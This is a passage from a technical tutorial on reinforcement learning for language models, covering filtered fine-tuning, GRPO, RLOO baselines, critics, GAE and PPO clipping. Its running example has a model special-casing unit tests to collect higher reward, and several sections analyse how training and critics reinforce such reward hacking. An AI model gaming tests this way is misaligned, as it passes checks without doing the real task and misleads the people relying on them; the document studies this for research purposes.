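With rewards of 0 and 1, the right side is the log-likelihood of the successes, up to scale. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound is exact at the reference policy and loosens as the model moves away from it. In the three-answer example with a pass/fail reward, the expected reward and the bound both start at 0.21. Once the model fits the filtered data completely, the expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.54.

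Their bandit example shows how the gap can reduce reward. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right arm always does. The reference policy picks each arm equally often, so the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model fine-tuned on them pulls right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, whereas always pulling right would give 1.

New samples would also fix this, since two more rounds of sampling and filtering raise the right arm's share to 4/5 and then 8/9. The 95:5 ratio stayed constant because both answers passed every time. If flaky tests reject the correct fix one time in three and never reject special-casing, the same arithmetic applies, and plain filtering multiplies the ratio by 1.5 each round, as reward weighting did.

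Qin and Springenberg's alternative, importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT), imitates further rounds of filtered fine-tuning without new samples. It multiplies each kept answer's log-likelihood by $q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As the model's probability of choosing the right arm rises, the stored right pulls count for more, and training ends at the best policy. The loss leaves out the failures but uses how often the reference policy tried each arm. The weights can become very large or concentrate on a few examples, so the method clips or smooths them.

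Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. With importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), the model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and ordinary SFT 60.6%. The traces came from a Gemini model whose probabilities are not public, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which weakens the connection to the theory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes a rerun of iw-SFT as a baseline. Its training behaviour was similar to that of the paper's own method, but its final performance was weaker.

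### What negative samples add

Every method so far except REINFORCE ignores wrong answers. One reason to drop them is stability. The log-likelihood of a wrong answer has no lower bound, so training on a fixed set of failures can keep lowering it indefinitely and ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the failures gives an objective with a maximum. However, the model then stays closer to the policy that generated the data and improves less before it needs new samples. Training on wrong answers is less risky with fresh samples, because an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the next batch.

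Xiong and colleagues measured how much the failures help. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four sampled answers per prompt and a reward of +1 or −1 for each answer. They tuned the settings separately for each method. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three test sets.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
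| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only from prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with PPO's correction for slightly outdated samples. It came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct answers. It learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed at around iteration 100. By then its entropy had fallen steeply, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to lost exploration. A change to the clipping rule that kept entropy higher improved later training, which supports this explanation.

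Some negative samples hurt training. Removing prompts on which all four answers were wrong improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, while removing the all-correct prompts helped little. All-wrong prompts have an expected gradient of zero and contribute only noise, which explains part of the harm. In the three-answer example, 39% of groups of four contain only broken fixes. Reinforce-Rej drops both all-wrong and all-correct prompts.

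Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mostly from discarding such prompts, which it does implicitly by subtracting each group's mean reward. This doesn't fit well with their result for REINFORCE with only the mean subtracted, which also gives zero weight to groups whose responses all receive the same reward, but did not improve the reward and drifted further from the initial model. The benefit of filtering is well supported, but their explanation of GRPO's success is less so.

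*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compares training on correct answers, wrong answers or both. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 54% when trained on correct answers only and 66% when trained on both. The 0.5B model did better with correct answers only, scoring 44% against 38%. Training on wrong answers alone gave 0% on Countdown for both models, but worked about as well as the other variants on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability over the alternatives, which helps only if some of them are good.

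Negative examples are of limited use against reward hacking because the checker determines which samples count as negative. A hack that passes is never among the failures, so lowering the probability of the broken fix raises the probability of both the correct fix and special-casing the tests.

### The argument that GRPO is fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, reduces to "filtered iterative SFT". Their argument has six premises:

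1. The state is only the text so far and transitions are deterministic, so a whole answer amounts to one bandit action. This holds for single answers but not for agents that use tools.
2. The only reward comes at the end, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This describes GRPO accurately. PPO can give tokens different credit, but it scored within half a point of GRPO on GSM8K with both of the larger models they tested.
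3. The reward is pass or fail, so each prompt has one advantage value for its correct answers and one for its wrong answers. Graded scores from a reward model break this step, as does the 1.5 in the three-answer example.
4. The KL penalty matters little and can go. In their own test on Countdown, however, its removal moved the 0.5B model from 37.7% to 42.4%.
5. Updates stay within PPO's clipping range, so the clipping can go too, at least during the derivation. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT with the correction for outdated samples but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so even rare clipping can matter.
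6. Equal weights for correct and wrong answers can replace GRPO's two advantage values. GRPO gives correct answers more weight when the model usually fails and less when it usually succeeds. Equal weights scored 5.5 points lower than GRPO on Countdown with the 1.5B model and 1.3 points higher on GSM8K with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct.

This leaves REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 on fresh samples, excluding prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. That is almost exactly Reinforce-Rej, although Samineni and colleagues describe Reinforce-Rej as excluding negative samples. The algebra holds for single answers with a pass/fail reward. It equally supports the reverse claim, that filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is RL, and ordinary SFT has no term that makes wrong answers less likely.

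The similar final scores on GSM8K are weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, starts at 0.07%, almost certainly because it didn't put its answers in the format the grader expected. Any method that teaches the format would then show a huge gain. The methods do differ on Countdown, which is the more demanding test.

Samineni and colleagues also suggest that current RL may only refine abilities the model already has. The reduction to fine-tuning doesn't establish this, since repeated reweighting can raise an answer's probability from 1% to nearly 100%. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a reason sampling and scoring can beat fitting a fixed dataset even when both amount to maximizing likelihood. On many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a simple verifier is easy to learn from preference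 data. RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple verifier.

### On-policy samples and forgetting

An SFT step on a demonstration $y^*$ is also a policy gradient step, with an unusual reward:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The reward for matching the demonstration is $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$, which is 5 for the correct fix and 100 for special-casing. One demonstration of special-casing pushes its logit up by 0.99, compared with an expected push of 0.013 from RL at the start. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) counters this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

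Large updates toward unlikely text may explain why SFT often damages abilities that the training data doesn't cover, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown. SFT on a 70B model's answers raised Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering the average on other tasks. REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points, also without loss, so GRPO's advantage estimate doesn't explain the lack of forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings.

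Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. On science questions, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, which is fine-tuning on newly sampled correct answers, retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but took all its samples from sources other than the model being trained forgot about as much as SFT. Across methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task, averaged under the base model. The usual RLHF penalty averages under the trained model instead. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence forgot even less than RL did.

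Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and that one batch of correct answers from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting, although complete filtering gives the smallest possible KL in theory. Sampling again at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the whole explanation. They reran experiments from both groups with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered SFT's accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points but improved its retention on older tasks by 9.27 points. Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most after training on a general-knowledge test, with a 38.5-point drop. In that case, SFT with a gentler setting matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss. Chen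 and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers and found that it learned too little, so finding the right setting may take some searching. Joshi and colleagues agree that the on-policy method they tested, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration, tolerates a wider range of settings.

A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) fits this account. Mild SFT raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no forgetting, while an aggressive run lowered both GSM8K accuracy and scores on older tasks. Forgetting also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot far more than a Qwen model when both were trained on a larger Qwen model's answers. The paper's theory predicts that RL amplifies every valid strategy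 the base model already has, while SFT reinforces only the demonstrated ones. In an RL run, any strategy the checker accepts counts as valid, which can include special-casing.

On-policy sampling therefore makes forgetting easier to avoid, but there are other ways to avoid it. This matters for experiments that fine-tune a model on transcripts of hacks because doing so takes less compute than discovering the hacks through RL. Side effects in such a model may come from unfamiliar text and a high learning rate. A control run on honest transcripts from the same source, with the same settings, would help separate those effects from the effects of learning to hack.

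## Baselines, value functions and advantage estimates

If every reward is positive, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every answer it samples, even the bad ones, so separating good answers from bad ones requires averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of the noise in these updates. Some methods use the average reward of other answers to the same prompt as the baseline, and others train a second network to predict it.

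### Why a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient

The score function averages to zero, so subtracting any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer from the reward leaves the expected gradient at $\nabla J$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove the same result for single actions, which here are tokens. The baseline $b(s_t)$ may then depend on the prompt and the text before token $t$. When these are held fixed, $b(s_t)$ is a constant, so its term averages to zero over token $t$. The proof fails if the baseline depends on token $t$ itself. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the answer's own reward makes every gradient zero.

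The noise does change. The table gives the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate of the gradient for the correct fix's logit at the start of the three-answer run. The estimate's mean is 0.157 for every cell.

| Baseline | Rewards 1, 0 and 1.5 | Same rewards plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Mean reward | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mean reward plus 0.585 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last row shows that the mean reward is a convenient baseline but not the best one. For this logit, the score function is 0.8 when the sample is a correct fix and −0.2 otherwise, so correct fixes cause most of the noise. A baseline of 0.80 reduces that noise because it is close to their reward. Schulman and colleagues say that subtracting the expected reward gives almost the lowest possible variance, but the variance can be well above the minimum when one answer is much more likely than the others, as the broken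 fix is here. Most methods still use the expected reward because the best baseline is different for each network weight.

### The leave-one-out baseline

The simplest baseline is a moving average of all rewards so far in training. It is one number for every prompt, so nearly all answers to easy prompts look good and nearly all answers to hard prompts look bad. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought a better one to RLHF under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It samples $K$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer with the average of the others:

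$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} r_j$$

Suppose eight samples from the three-answer example contain two correct fixes, five broken fixes and one special-casing answer. The rewards sum to 3.5.

| Answer | Samples | Reward | Mean of the other seven | Advantage | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | +0.785 |
| Broken fix | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.215 |
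| Test special-casing | 1 | 1.5 | 0.29 | +1.21 | +1.285 |

The exact advantages subtract the true mean of 0.215. This batch did better than average, so its baselines are too high and broken fixes get more than twice the penalty they should. Only 8% of such batches contain any special-casing, but this one does, and it raises the special-casing logit by about twelve times the expected amount, almost as much as it raises the logit of the correct fix.

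As Lambert explains, leaving out an answer's own reward keeps its baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Including it would multiply the expected gradient by $(K-1)/K$, here 7/8, without changing its direction. GRPO subtracts a mean that includes the answer's own reward, then rescales the result.

RLOO advantages always sum to zero within a group, so a plot of the average advantage is flat whether or not training works. Each advantage also depends on the rewards of the other answers in the group. If seven of eight answers special-case the tests and one fixes the bug, the honest fix has an advantage of −0.50 and each hack has only +0.07. A small advantage for hacks therefore doesn't mean training no longer favours them.

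*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of RLHF, lists lower memory use as a benefit of RLOO, since no value network stays loaded. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT across their preference datasets and models. Those experiments scored whole answers with a reward model. They provide less evidence about long reasoning, where a single baseline per prompt applies to thousands of tokens.

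### Values within an answer

A value function extends the idea of a typical reward to every point in an answer. Three definitions go together:

- $V(s_t)$, the *state value*, is the expected return from state $s_t$ if the current policy writes the rest.
- $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the *action value*, is the expected return if the next token is $a_t$ and the policy then continues as usual.
- $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$ is the *advantage* of that token.

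$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's next-token probabilities, so the advantages at any state average to zero.

The *Bellman relation* links values at successive steps. In general, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so with no discount

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}), \qquad A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

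If the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is how much it changes the expected score. With a pass/fail reward, $V$ is the probability of passing. A line of reasoning that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.7 has an advantage of 0.4.

These quantities depend on the policy as well as the text. In the three-answer example, the prompt's value is 0.215 before training and about 1 at update 230. A half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one.

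### Training a critic

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so PPO trains a network $V_\phi$, the *critic*, to predict it. The critic is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model or of the reward model, with an output layer that gives one number per token. Training minimizes the squared distance between its predictions and the returns that followed:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

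When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same target. A passing answer of 500 tokens gives 500 training examples with the target 1, even at points where the model had just made a mistake that it later corrected. The loss is smallest when each prediction equals the average return from that state, so with enough data the critic would learn $V$. But a long stretch of reasoning almost never occurs twice, so the critic is usually trained on only one outcome per state and has to generalize from similar text.

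Schulman and colleagues compute advantages before training the critic on the current batch. If the critic trained first and memorized the batch, it would predict every outcome perfectly, and the policy gradient would be zero.

### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

The *temporal-difference (TD) error* compares two successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

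In text generation, this equals the token's advantage if the critic is perfect, but otherwise it contains the errors of both predictions. The alternative is to wait for the actual outcome and use $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors can't bias the gradient, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the answer.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated robots, mixes the two. An estimate that looks $k$ steps ahead uses $k$ real rewards and then the critic's prediction. GAE averages the estimates for all $k$ with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and the average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

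$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

For example, suppose a three-token answer receives a final reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 before the first, second and third tokens. With no discount, the TD errors are $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

| Advantage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
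| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.3 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the first token gets the most credit although it helped least, because the predicted chance of success was lowest before it. If the same answer had failed, the advantages at $\lambda = 1$ would be −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7. The policy succeeds 30% of the time after the first token, so that token's estimate averages $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times (-0.2) = 0.1$, which is its true advantage. In a single answer, though, the estimate is a poor measure of what a token contributed, so it helps to check $\lambda$ before interpreting tokens coloured by advantage.

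At $\lambda = 0$, the failed answer would have advantages of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.7, so the update would still reinforce the first two tokens and penalize only the last. People want a critic for this precise credit assignment, but it is only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

The robots learned best with $\lambda$ between about 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.95 carried over as a common default in PPO code for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this choice on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model. Reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so there is less noise to remove and the critic's bias hurts more than the noise reduction helps.

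### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

The default $\lambda = 0.95$ works less well for long answers, because a TD error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The final reward then has little direct effect on the advantages of early tokens, which depend almost entirely on the critic.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a training failure to this dependence. When they applied standard PPO to competition mathematics, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began. The grader checked only the final answer, regardless of length, so the cause had to lie in the advantages. They had initialized the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and tends to give incomplete text low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose along each answer even when the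 reasoning made no progress. Each rise produced a positive TD error, and early tokens accumulated more of these errors than late ones, which pushed the policy toward short answers. Someone who saw only the length curve could blame a length bias in the grader or suspect reward hacking.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO. *Value pretraining* trains the critic on answers from a frozen policy before RL starts. *Decoupled GAE* uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength, and keeps $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. Together these changes raised PPO's score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's advantage estimate without adding bias. That is true of the baseline term $-V_\phi(s_t)$, but at $\lambda = 0.95$ the estimate also contains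 value predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient.

### How well critics rank reasoning steps

With text, a researcher can check a critic directly by stopping an answer at any point, letting the policy finish it many times and averaging the results. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, did this with 256 continuations per state for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so at close to the chance rate of 20%.

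The usual diagnostic, *explained variance*, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It was probably high because much of the variation is between easy and hard problems, so a critic can score well by recognizing the problem, even if it can't compare two ways of continuing. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of an answer, where the text is less like its training data. However, the test of choosing among five steps is somewhat harsh, because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, which makes the choice hard and of little importance.

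VinePPO replaces the critic by sampling continuations from each step, nine by default. This saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7B critic and its optimizer would need, but makes each iteration up to twice as slow for the 7B model and five times as slow for a 1.1B model. Each update was better, so on the MATH dataset the 7B model still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and the 1.1B model in about one third.

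The problem persists in newer models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, used Qwen3-8B-Base to test whether the critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the chance of success between two points in an answer. It did so 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. In one answer, the chance of success fell by 0.99 after an incorrect statement that an equation had only one solution, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

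Their remedy changes what the critic outputs. With a pass/fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{pass})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{fail})}$$

where $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\,(V/(1-V))$. Each token shifts the log-odds of success by an amount that depends on how much more typical it is of passing answers than of failing ones. Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) therefore has the critic output one increment per token and adds them up. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 7.0 points higher than PPO's for a 4B model and 8.4 points higher for an 8B model.

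It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better credit for individual steps. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and compared critics under the same loss, the new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time and the standard one 50.7%. Their main runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, so in theory a better critic reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value. The TPPO runs had smaller gradient norms, which is consistent with less noise.

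### The case for keeping critics

RLOO and GRPO drop the critic, which looks reasonable when critics are this poor. The argument for keeping critics is that if a whole answer gets a single advantage, training discourages the correct steps in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ruined it.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this case in *VAPO* with results on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They combined value pretraining and decoupled GAE with five other changes. One of the five sets the policy's $\lambda$ from the answer length $l$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which gives 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000.

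| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

The ablations show how much a critic's performance depends on its setup. If PPO loses to GRPO in a single comparison, the reason may only be that nobody pretrained the critic. The ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the critic itself, since about six of those points disappear without the imitation term, which a method with no critic could also use.

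Wang and colleagues reran VAPO on smaller models. It scored 32.0 against PPO's 34.6 at 4B, and 37.6 against PPO's 37.5 at 8B. Their PPO baseline already used $\lambda = 1$, which avoids the decaying reward signal that VAPO was partly built to fix, and they limited training answers to 8,192 tokens. VAPO may therefore help most with longer answers or a worse starting configuration.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that ordinary critics fail because they must produce a number in a single pass through the network. Complexity theory suggests that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass allows, however large the network. To test this, they trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen policy. Error barely changed with size and varied widely between random seeds. They then built *generative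 critics*, which write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These had lower error at every size, and their error fell as size increased.

| Candidate next steps | Chance | Ordinary critic picks the best | Generative critic picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

The ordinary critic does better here than in *VinePPO*, possibly because the policy was fixed. During RL, the critic has to keep up with a changing policy. General ability doesn't replace training on the policy. GPT-5, prompted to estimate the chance of success, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic.

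An 8B model trained by RL with generative critics averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO, 49.9% for RLOO and 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic. Generative critics also beat GRPO and ordinary critics in runs with other random seeds. The lead is small for a method that uses about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and a fair comparison would also show how much GRPO improves with the same extra computation.

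### Critics trained on a proxy reward

A critic trained with a squared-error loss learns to predict the average reward the policy will collect from each state. If that reward is a proxy, the critic assigns high values to states from which the policy is likely to score well on the proxy, including those that lead to a hack. A more accurate critic gives these states values closer to their average proxy reward.

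Suppose in the three-answer example the model writes a line that checks whether the input is one of the test cases. From there it completes the special-casing 90% of the time and otherwise leaves a broken fix. The expected proxy reward is now $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, up from 0.215 at the prompt, so the line's advantage under an accurate critic is +1.135. Under the true reward, the value falls from 0.20 to 0, so the line's advantage is −0.20.

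The critic can also reinforce a hack that fails. If the model writes the line but then returns the wrong outputs, the reward is 0. The line's advantage is then −0.215 at $\lambda = 1$, but it is still +1.135 at $\lambda = 0$, where later tokens get the negative advantage instead. A policy can therefore learn to start hacking from failed attempts if the critic has already learned from successful ones.

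Shan and colleagues describe value estimates as resistant to reward hacking, unlike models that reward each reasoning step, because a baseline adds no new target for the policy to exploit. This is exactly true at $\lambda = 1$, but at lower settings a policy can gain advantage from text that the critic overrates. At any setting, a baseline offers no protection against flaws in the grader. A high critic value is therefore a forecast of the proxy reward and shouldn't count as evidence that an answer is going well. Training a second critic on true-reward labels for the same rollouts would show where in an answer the two critics' forecasts diverge.

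## PPO and training on samples from an older policy

Because generation is slow, most systems make several updates on each batch. The first update changes the weights, so the remaining updates learn from an older policy's answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeating the plain policy gradient on one batch often causes "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reweights the old samples and removes some of the incentive to move far from the policy that generated them.

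### The importance ratio

Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probability turns an average over the current policy's answers into an average over the old policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

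The fraction is the *importance ratio*. Suppose a few updates change the three-answer policy's probabilities from 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, so the ratios are 2.5, 0.51 and 10. The new policy's expected proxy reward is 0.65, and reweighting the old samples gives the same value, $0.20 \times 2.5 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 \times 1.5 = 0.65$.

The correction is exact on average but noisy, because 1% of the samples must represent a tenth of the new policy's behaviour. The page *training inference mismatch*, from the documentation of the training library swift, measures this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$ for weights $w$. Here it is 0.41, so 100 old samples give about as precise an estimate as 41 fresh ones. A small batch with no special-casing would give about 0.56, so the measure looks better when the batch misses the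 answer with the largest ratio.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, which becomes extreme very quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. PPO therefore uses one ratio per token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects only the choice of the next token. The text before that token and the rest of the answer, which determines the token's advantage, still come from the old policy. PPO starts from the *surrogate objective* $\mathbb{E}[\rho_t A_t]$, whose gradient equals the policy gradient when $\rho_t = 1$ and approximates it less accurately as the new policy moves further from the old one.

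### The trust region

A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, proves that the true expected return is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Raising this lower bound at every step never makes the policy worse. In practice, TRPO maximizes the surrogate under a limit on the average KL divergence. This needs second-order information about the objective, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

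Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for text, with no discount and a single reward per answer. If $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward and $T$ the maximum answer length, the gain in expected reward is at least the surrogate gain minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$D_{\max}$ is the largest *total variation* in any state, meaning the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a $D_{\max}$ of 0.001, this term is 2.0, so the guarantee is empty if rewards are between 0 and 1. The theory gives a reason to keep updates small, but the size that works in practice has to be found by experiment.

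### PPO's clipped objective

PPO replaces the KL constraint with a rule that needs only the ratio:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. The table shows an example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, for a token that had a probability of 0.50 when the old policy sampled it and now has a probability of 0.35, 0.55 or 0.65.

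| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Push up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Push up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | Push down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Push down |

The gradient is zero only when the token's probability has already moved in the desired direction and past the edge of the band. If the probability has moved the wrong way, PPO still corrects it, however far it has moved. In the last row, nothing limits the ratio, so a token with negative advantage that has become 50 times more likely gets 50 times the weight. Some code therefore also drops negative-advantage tokens with a ratio above 3.

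Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The surrogate objective with neither clipping nor a KL penalty scored −0.39, mainly because it failed badly on one task. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at $\epsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. That penalty measured distance from the old policy, not from the reference policy. The common default of $\epsilon = 0.2$ comes from these tests, in which the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

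For a language model, the full loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    generate answers to a batch of prompts with the current weights
    store old_logp, the log-probability of every sampled token
    score the answers and compute an advantage for every token
    for each of K passes over the batch:
        for each minibatch:
            ratio       = exp(logp(current weights) - old_logp)
            clipped     = clip(ratio, 1 - ε, 1 + ε)
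            policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * advantage, clipped * advantage))
            value_loss  = mean((value - target)^2)
            update the weights on policy_loss + c * value_loss
```

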